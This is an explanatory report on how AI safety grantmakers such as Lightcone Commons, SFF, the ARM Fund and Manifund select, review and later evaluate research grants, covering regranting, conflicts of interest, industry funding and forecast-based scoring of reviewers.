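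Lightcone Commons plans a funding round every three months, which is slow for a researcher whose salary is about to run out. It therefore lets donors give budgets to individual "direct grantors", who can pay a project immediately. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project is also awarded money in the next round, the first $10,000 of that award goes back into the grantor's budget. If the project is rejected in the round, the grantor may have less to give away next time.

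The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a similar arrangement called speculation grants, and the people making them do not always agree with the recommenders. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that speculation grants had already paid some projects a total of $0.59 million more than the recommenders later thought those projects should get.

Lightcone Commons expected to distribute between $15 million and $25 million in its first round. Tallinn provisionally offered $10 million, on condition that others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, offered about $5 million. These two offers make up about three-fifths of the money on the donor list. Applications closed on 23 August, and the platform plans to announce its recommendations around 23 October 2026, so there are no results to judge yet.

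### Public comment

A funder can also ask the public to help assess proposals. In summer 2026, grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects that need money, held a $1 million round for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Most of each application was public. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* invited anyone to comment on or endorse applications, but three reviewers made the decisions. The organisers reserved $100,000 for the best commenters to give away.

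Commenters may know things that three reviewers do not, such as that someone has already run the proposed experiment. A funder can also use their comments as work samples to identify people with good judgement. Few people can assess this research, so finding those who can may be more valuable than the comments' effect on any one grant.

Public comment has some weaknesses. The first few comments may sway the rest, well-known applicants can attract endorsements from friends, and a junior researcher may not want to criticise a possible future employer. The organisers considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others but decided not to in the first round. Applicants also risk losing an idea to a rival, although the platform let them keep some sensitive details private.

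According to Manifund (2026), which handles the payments, the reviewers were to decide by 28 July, only 15 days after the deadline for priority review. The organisers do not seem to have reported the results. Grantees have to post public updates every quarter, so the first should appear around the end of October.

### Projects that could do harm

Funders of AI safety research risk more than wasted money, because research that succeeds can also do damage. If the statisticians built a cheap and reliable monitor for sabotage, AI companies could run their existing systems more safely, but they might also feel able to release more powerful ones sooner.

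The ARM Fund says it tries to screen out projects with a high probability of serious harm. It is particularly worried about work that would significantly speed up AI progress, leaving less time to prepare for the risks. It also tries to avoid "safety-washing", which means making a dangerous system look safe.

Lightcone Commons leaves this judgement to each donor. Nobody can veto another donor's grant. Habryka may refuse to process a grant through the platform's own charity or company, but the donor can still pay the project directly.

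This difference matters more as the number of funders grows. Suppose five people assess projects independently, and each approves a good project half the time and mistakes a harmful project for a good one a tenth of the time.

| Who has to approve | Chance of funding a good project | Chance of funding a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| One person, acting alone | 50% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 97% | 41% |
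| At least three of five | 50% | 1% |
| All five | 3% | Close to zero |

If any one of the five assessors can fund a project, a good project is nearly twice as likely to get money as with a single assessor, but a harmful one is four times as likely. The real differences would be smaller, because assessors share many opinions and limited budgets force them to turn down projects they like.

A funder can use different rules for different projects. One person's approval should be enough for a study whose only risk is wasted money, while work that might speed up AI development or reveal how to evade a safeguard could need several approvals. Deciding which projects need several is hard because researchers disagree about what speeds up AI, and applicants have little reason to point out the dangers of their own work.

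### Too few people who can judge

In SFF's 2026 round, recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or at most nine minutes on each. Mowshowitz consistently spent more than 30 hours on these rounds, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. He wrote that nobody could keep track of so many applications and that the process was breaking down.

Those 200 applications had already passed a first stage, because an application normally needs a speculation grant to enter the round, although a recommender can add an application without one. Passing this stage therefore depends on finding one supporter with a budget, which is harder for someone who knows nobody in the field.

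Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. This should produce better-informed opinions, and Mowshowitz plans to work this way. However, a proposal that fits nobody's expertise may get only a quick reading and a star rating from the platform's staff. This could happen to the statisticians' proposal if the evaluators who understand AI monitoring don't feel able to assess the trial design and the others skip anything technical. At SFF, by contrast, at least one recommender has to investigate each application in the round.

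Funders have also drawn on many of the same people. All three reviewers for grantmaking.ai, Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, are Manifund regrantors. Habryka has worked on SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, and assessed AI proposals for ACX Grants, a programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. Caleb Parikh heads the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund. He is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, to which each of those funds planned to contribute about $2 million.

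This overlap has some advantages, since experienced evaluators recognise repeat applicants and know which projects have failed before. But an applicant misjudged by one evaluator may meet the same evaluator at the next fund. Sharing applications could make this problem worse or better. Lightcone Commons has imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. This saves applicants work, and it gives other evaluators a chance to disagree if they form their own opinions.

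Some good proposals fail because a funder can't find anyone to assess them. ACX Grants funds many kinds of projects, including AI safety research. In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Scott Alexander (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants. He told unsuccessful applicants that many had great ideas, and that he had turned some down because his team could not evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable.

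About 100 people offered to evaluate or advise but were never asked to, because no application clearly matched their expertise. A funder that wants more reviewers should therefore recruit them to fill specific gaps in expertise, ideally after a first look at the applications. A general appeal may attract many volunteers but nobody who understands a given proposal.

A funder can instead take a small gamble. According to *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), the programme gave $20,000 in the previous round to a man who wanted to build mosquito-hunting drones, even though its evaluators did not know enough about drones to check all his calculations. This was reasonable for a prototype that would soon either work or not. A similar grant for a theoretical AI project would be harder to defend, because the evaluators might be no better able to judge the finished work than the proposal.

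### Conflicts of interest

In a small field, the people best qualified to judge an application have often worked with the applicant or want money for similar research. A funder that excluded everyone with a connection might have nobody left who understood the proposal. In its early years, the Long-Term Future Fund recorded possible conflicts of interest next to each application in a shared spreadsheet, and the other managers decided whether the manager concerned should withdraw from the vote. This deals with close friendships and shared employers, but a manager may not notice a milder bias, such as a preference for their own line of research.

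ACX Grants sometimes brings in a second funder. In 2025 it gave $50,000 each to two projects run by its own evaluators, one making germ-killing lamps and the other forecasting disasters, and shared the cost with an outside funder. This is better than only declaring the conflict of interest, because someone with no ties to the applicants also has money at stake, but it helps much less if the outside funder relies on the first funder's opinion. Some other applicants missed out because their conflicts were too complicated, so knowing the funder can also be a disadvantage.

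Manifund's regrantors can disclose their interests publicly. Lauren Mangla, for example, gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and mentioned that her employer was working with it on new projects. Disclosure gives readers a reason to be careful, but the regrantor still decides alone. At SFF, some recommenders have stayed anonymous, which protects them from lobbying but prevents outsiders from checking their connections.

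One person can hold several roles at once. Habryka, for example, runs Lightcone Commons, chooses most of its evaluators and is one himself, while Lightcone Infrastructure depends partly on donations. His staff rate each application before the evaluators read it, and one commenter asked whether this would steer money according to the staff's own criteria. There is no evidence that he has misused any of these roles, and donors can bring their own evaluators. Still, a donor who relies on the platform's evaluators should find out which projects those evaluators have worked for.

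The platform pays evaluators 2 percent of the money that donors direct through them. An evaluator who attracts $1 million earns $20,000 for what Lightcone Commons estimates is at least 60 to 80 hours' work in the first round. The payment should help with the shortage of reviewers, but it rewards evaluators for winning donors' trust early in a round, long before anyone knows whether their recommendations were good.

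### Money from AI companies

AI companies pay for some of the research that might lead to criticism of their products. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Tallinn and several foundations. The fund chose 11 projects from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents. OpenAI also put £5.6 million into the £27 million Alignment Project, according to AISI.

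Companies have good reasons to support this research, and their staff know which technical problems are urgent. But a company might steer money away from questions whose answers would embarrass it, and grantees may soften their conclusions if they hope for another grant or need access to the company's models.

One safeguard is to have an independent body run the fund. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the AI Safety Fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the four companies founded, took over. Outside management protects grantees only while it lasts, so a funder should plan for a replacement. Mixing company money with money from other sources also helps, because a grantee who criticises the companies can ask another funder for support.

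Individual donors can have similar interests. Mowshowitz expects a lot of new money from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. An employee who has sold every share has less reason to protect the company than one who has kept most of them, but may still agree with the company about which risks matter.

### Do funders need formal criteria?

Some critics say that AI safety funders rely too much on intuition. The most detailed complaint came in 2025 from the head of an advocacy group that several of these funders had turned down. He had helped run competitions for homelessness funding, where panels used published scoring guides. A project could earn up to eight points, for instance, for providing as many apartments as it had promised. The AI safety funders sent him either a form letter or a few general paragraphs, with no scores. He could not tell what they had wanted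 or whether they had judged other applicants by the same standard.

He would let funders overrule a points total if they wrote down why. He argued that people who never connect a decision to their stated principles often drift towards whatever feels familiar, which for former researchers means more research. He had an obvious grievance, but his argument does not depend on whether his own group deserved the money.

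The funders do have criteria. The ARM Fund says it considers how a project would reduce risk, the applicant's track record, what extra money would achieve, and what other funders could learn from the result, among other things. But it does not say how much each factor counts, or what distinguishes a score of 3 from a score of 2.

Funders who prefer informal judgement worry that fixed rules reward conformity. Mowshowitz predicts that donors who leave decisions to highly bureaucratic organisations will mostly fund safe, easily explained choices and miss small and strange projects. He also expects those organisations to make the same mistakes as each other. The ARM Fund's managers disagree about which dangers are most serious, and the fund regards this as a strength. With a single scoring guide, they would have to settle the disagreement or hide it.

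Another objection is that a manager with hundreds of applications doesn't have time to write a detailed explanation for each, and rejected applicants may reply with arguments that take up still more time. This is a stronger reason for sending short letters than for having no scoring guide, since the funder writes the guide only once.

Structured interviews predict job performance much better than unstructured ones, which suggests that asking everyone the same questions helps. But the French hospital reviewers who accepted the same criteria still weighted them very differently, so publishing the criteria without weights would probably change little.

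The comparison with homelessness services is also weaker than it looks. A panel can count apartments, which are roughly what the funder wanted, but there is no agreed measure of progress towards safe AI. If a funder awarded points for published papers, the statisticians would have a reason to split one careful study into three thin ones. The critic noted a similar problem with scoring advocates on their meetings with Congressional staff, since they might hold many pointless ones, and he proposed scoring the quality of the meetings too. But somebody would then have to judge quality, which is even harder for research than for meetings.

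A funder can award points for criteria it can define clearly, such as a realistic budget or evidence that the team can run the experiment. To assess how promising the idea is, it can ask each assessor for a short written judgement that includes their main objection to the proposal. It could then send that objection to the applicant with little extra work. SFF already asks its recommenders to give some feedback to the organisations they evaluate.

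## How does a funder find out whether it chose well?

A funder can check its choices by comparing the applicants it funded with those it rejected, or by recording predictions before the results come in and scoring them afterwards. Its grantees' success doesn't by itself show that it chose well, because some of them might have done the same work without the grant, and some rejected applicants might have done better with it. AI safety funders have published a little of this evidence, but almost none about the applicants they rejected.

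Suppose 12 of a funder's 20 grantees succeed, but 11 would have succeeded without the grant. The grants produced one extra success. Now suppose the funder had instead chosen 20 applicants it rejected, of whom 2 would have succeeded without money and 10 with it. Those grants would have produced eight extra successes. The funder would have had fewer successes to report, 10 instead of 12, but its money would have done more good. Funders that prefer established researchers are particularly at risk of choosing badly in this way, because those researchers can often find money elsewhere.

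### Comparing winners with losers

One method is to compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it, as the studies of Dutch researchers and American energy firms did. This assumes the two groups are about equally good, which is usually plausible. Stafford's *Distributed Peer Review*, for example, found that rerunning a scheme in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals would very probably have produced different winners. The assumption fails if staff move their favourites across the line.

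The method also needs many grants. If, among applicants near the line, 50 percent of winners and 30 percent of losers succeed, a funder needs about 90 applicants on each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A funder with ten close winners and ten close losers per round would need nine rounds. Even then, the funder would learn only how its money affects borderline applicants, not whether it was right to reject the bottom half.

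If a funder chooses at random among close cases, the winners and losers will be alike on average, so it can compare them without assuming that neighbours in the ranking are alike. A funder that already draws lots needs to do little more than keep track of the losers. But if many of them find money elsewhere, the comparison will understate the effect of a grant. To test its reviewers as well, the funder would have to include some low-scoring proposals in the draw.

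Following up everyone the funder rejected covers the whole range of applicants, but the results are harder to interpret because the winners had money and most of the losers did not. If rejected applicants do as well as the grantees, the funder probably misjudged them, but if they do worse, the funder learns little. Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, cite studies in which top-ranked rejected proposals did better than accepted ones on publication measures. A funder making this comparison should pick the rejected applicants by their scores at the time, because those who did best later could beat the average grantee however well the funder had chosen.

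A funder can trace rejected work without a survey. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) describes a study in which Li searched for published articles with titles similar to those of funded and unfunded proposals. This method would miss applicants who dropped the idea and did something better.

Franzoni and colleagues had 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, but could see outcomes only for the projects it had funded. To correct for this, they estimated each proposal's chance of funding, partly from how busy its reviewers were that month, and adjusted for it. This assumes that reviewers' workload affects the decision but is unrelated to the quality of the research. The assumption could fail if a fashionable subject brought its specialists more proposals and weaker ones. With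 the correction, only scores from specialists in a proposal's subject predicted later results. Their low scores were generally accurate, but their high scores had large errors.

### Turning reviews into forecasts

A forecast is easier to check than a rating, because no later event can prove a reviewer wrong for calling a proposal "strong" or giving it a 6. In a forecast, the reviewer states the probability that a project will reach a named milestone by a certain date, such as a 70 percent chance that the two statisticians from the earlier example will release a working test of their monitor by December 2027. Someone then checks whether the project reached the milestone in time.

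The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − y)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the project reached its milestone and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible score is 1, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The table shows the scores for two reviewers on four projects.

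| Project | Reached milestone? | Reviewer 1 | Squared error | Reviewer 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| B | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| C | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| D | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | 0.21 | | 0.16 |

Both reviewers expected C to succeed, but Reviewer 2 was less sure and so gets the better score. If C had succeeded, Reviewer 1 would have had the better score, 0.01 against 0.11. Since one project can reverse the order, a funder needs far more than four forecasts before it trusts one reviewer over another. In the long run, exaggerating makes a reviewer's score worse. A reviewer who correctly believes that a project has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score of 0.25 by saying 90 percent.

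A funder can compare projects by multiplying each one's chance of success by the value of succeeding. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, tried this in 2023 with Metaculus, a forecasting website. *Predicting Progress* (Wu, 2024) reports that the pilot collected 19 reviews of five life-science proposals. Reviewers forecast whether each project would reach two milestones and how much each milestone would matter, on a scale where each extra point doubled the impact. On this scale, a 30 percent chance of an 8 is worth more than a 90 percent chance of a 5, because an 8 counts for eight times as much as a 5.

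Most of the reviewers liked the approach, though some felt they were guessing. A few complained that researchers could technically meet a milestone without achieving its purpose. One milestone was to screen tens of thousands of virus genes and publish "promising new interactions". A reviewer wanted to split it into five steps, including a check that the genes worked under the test conditions. Wu concludes that applicants should not set their own milestones alone. Nobody knows yet whether the forecasts were accurate, because the projects were hypothetical grants with deadlines at the end of 2030.

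Forecasting also does little to show which good projects a funder wrongly rejected, because the funder cannot test a pessimistic forecast about a project it turned down. It would have to fund a few projects that its reviewers expected to do poorly to find out whether they were too pessimistic.

### How accurate have grantmakers been?

Staff at Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. By March 2022 they had made 2,850, on subjects from vaccines to hen welfare. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that 1,345 of these were due for scoring and that staff had judged 743 of them true or false.

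The Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than saying 50 percent every time. Staff were mostly well calibrated, so calibration was not the main problem. Good calibration means, for example, that events forecast as 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time. The clearest exception was events staff considered more than 90 percent likely, which happened only slightly more than half the time. There were only eight of these, enough to suggest overconfidence but too few to measure it.

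Staff were weaker at resolution, which means telling the events that will happen from those that won't. The Brier score combines the two abilities:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, which here was about half the time. Perfect forecasts would have had a resolution of 0.25, and the staff's resolution was about 15 percent of that. Prieto notes that the staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Spending longer might help, but he was unsure whether it would be worth the time.

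These figures may overstate how well staff predicted, because the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. That person could have picked easy events or settled unclear cases in their own favour, perhaps without realising it. Some predictions were about Open Philanthropy's own opinions, such as an 80 percent chance that it would want to renew a grant. Staff had also not yet scored 487 overdue predictions, which may differ from the others. No newer public tally seems to exist.

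GiveWell, which recommends grants to global health programmes, made 660 forecasts about its grants between 2021 and 2023. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 that had resolved. GiveWell's researchers had given slightly too low a probability to unlikely events and slightly too high a probability to likely ones. They and their grantees also often expected work to finish sooner than it did. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a GiveWell researcher described a grant that turned out about twice as cost-effective as expected, and said the main lesson was that estimates made before a grant are "pretty noisy".

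In summer 2026, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, published forecasts for AI safety projects at several levels of funding, including none. Donors need this comparison, but only one of these levels will occur, so nobody can check the predicted difference for a single project. The milestones being forecast are also very strict. For Forethought, the research group mentioned earlier, two official documents from governments or leading AI companies must cite its new work by December 2028 as a basis for action. FutureSearch thinks many such organisations already privately use tools from Transluce, another grantee, but this does not count. The forecasts may therefore reflect how often official documents cite outside groups more than how useful those groups are.

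### Can experts predict research results?

Experts can predict to some extent what a study will find. *Forecasting Social Science* analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 projects, of which 66 had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments, but their average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be larger. Funders therefore have reason to average several people's forecasts and to discount claims of large effects. Forecasts of a single study can be less accurate. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues asked doctoral students, academics and policy practitioners to predict the results of a field trial, and their forecasts were inaccurate.

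It appears to be much harder to predict from a grant proposal whether the resulting work will be reproducible. In *Using an Open Science Checklist in Grant Proposal Reviews to Predict Reproducibility*, two groups of mock reviewers read funded proposals and predicted whether others could reproduce the main result of a publication from each project. The researchers could reproduce only 7 of 101. Reviewers without a checklist expected 76 to be reproducible and were right about six, or 8 percent, which is hardly better than picking publications at random. Reviewers with a checklist of open research practices chose only 17 and were right about two, so they wrongly chose fewer publications but missed five of the seven that were reproducible.

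A funder can test its reviewers without waiting years by giving them old proposals whose outcomes it already knows. It should leave out any that the reviewers recognise. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) is a registered trial that randomly gives biomedical scientists a proposal closer to or further from their own work, then compares their predictions with what the project achieved. It was due to finish in early 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

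### Looking back at AI safety grants

The most useful public review of early grants in this field is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). Sempere looked at 23 grants worth $803,650, at least two years after the Long-Term Future Fund made them. The fund had published its reasons for many of the grants, so he could compare the results with what the fund had hoped for.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of money |
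|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, met or exceeded expectations. If all six grants with unknown outcomes did too, the figure would be 74 percent. Sempere relied mainly on brief internet searches. When he followed up on some of the quieter grantees, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

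One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. But he already had a channel and about $12,000 a year from supporters, so he would probably have made some of those videos anyway. It is also unclear how many viewers went on to do anything about AI safety. Another $50,000 went to a community centre in Moscow, whose organiser said the grant had kept it open until it could support itself. Sempere judged this grant as successful as expected, relying mostly on the organiser's word.

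Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. This supports using track records, though it is only an impression from 23 grants. Sempere found the overall success rate intuitively disappointing but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The review cannot settle whether it was, because it has no information on the applicants the fund rejected.

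No comparable review seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although grants from 2022 and 2023 are old enough to review.

### What funders publish

Outsiders can rarely do this work themselves. Manifund's list of regrants omits rejections, scores and outcomes. The Long-Term Future Fund has published acceptance rates and, in *The grant decision boundary*, fictionalised versions of applications it narrowly accepted or rejected. These show donors roughly where the line is, but donors can't use them to check how the applicants later did. Real grantees can be hard to follow too. Bergal and colleagues report that 52 of the fund's 327 grantees in one period asked it not to report on their grants publicly.

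GiveWell publishes forecasts on its grant pages, so anyone can check them later. The recent grantmaking.ai round may also be unusually easy to study, because most of each application was public, whether it won or lost.

Funders have good reasons to keep some findings private. Sempere shared his verdicts on individual grantees with some of the fund's managers but did not publish them, because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and because he might have been wrong. A funder could protect applicants by publishing totals for each band of scores, with rejected applicants included. It should ask on the application form for permission to contact applicants three years later, since many will have changed jobs and email addresses by then.

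### When good choices look bad

A few projects may account for most of the value of a research programme, which makes it hard to tell good judgement from luck. Suppose 2 percent of one funder's grants lead to a major advance and 4 percent of another's. After 100 grants each, the first funder will have produced at least as many major advances as the second about 27 percent of the time. Making 100 grants at 20 a year takes five years, and the funder must then wait for any advances to appear.

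Long delays also make forecasts hard to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many old forecasts covering ten years or more were too vague to judge. Even when a forecast was precise, it could be hard to find out what had happened. Funders can score nearer milestones instead, but a project can meet all of them and still produce nothing useful.

A grant may have been an excellent choice even if the statisticians' monitor turns out not to work, so the funder should ask for two forecasts, one on whether the pair will complete a sound test and another on what the test will show. A failure is worth more if most experts had thought it unlikely. The Sloan Foundation is funding a platform where social scientists register predictions before they collect data, partly to help journals recognise the value of null results. Bornmann and Schweiger suggest tying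 grants to registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the results whatever they are.

Grantmakers can also improve their Brier scores by choosing easy milestones. Someone who gives a 95 percent chance that a university will hire a researcher within a year will usually be right but tell the funder almost nothing. A funder should compare forecasters only on the same milestones, and have someone other than the forecasters write the milestones and judge whether the project met them.
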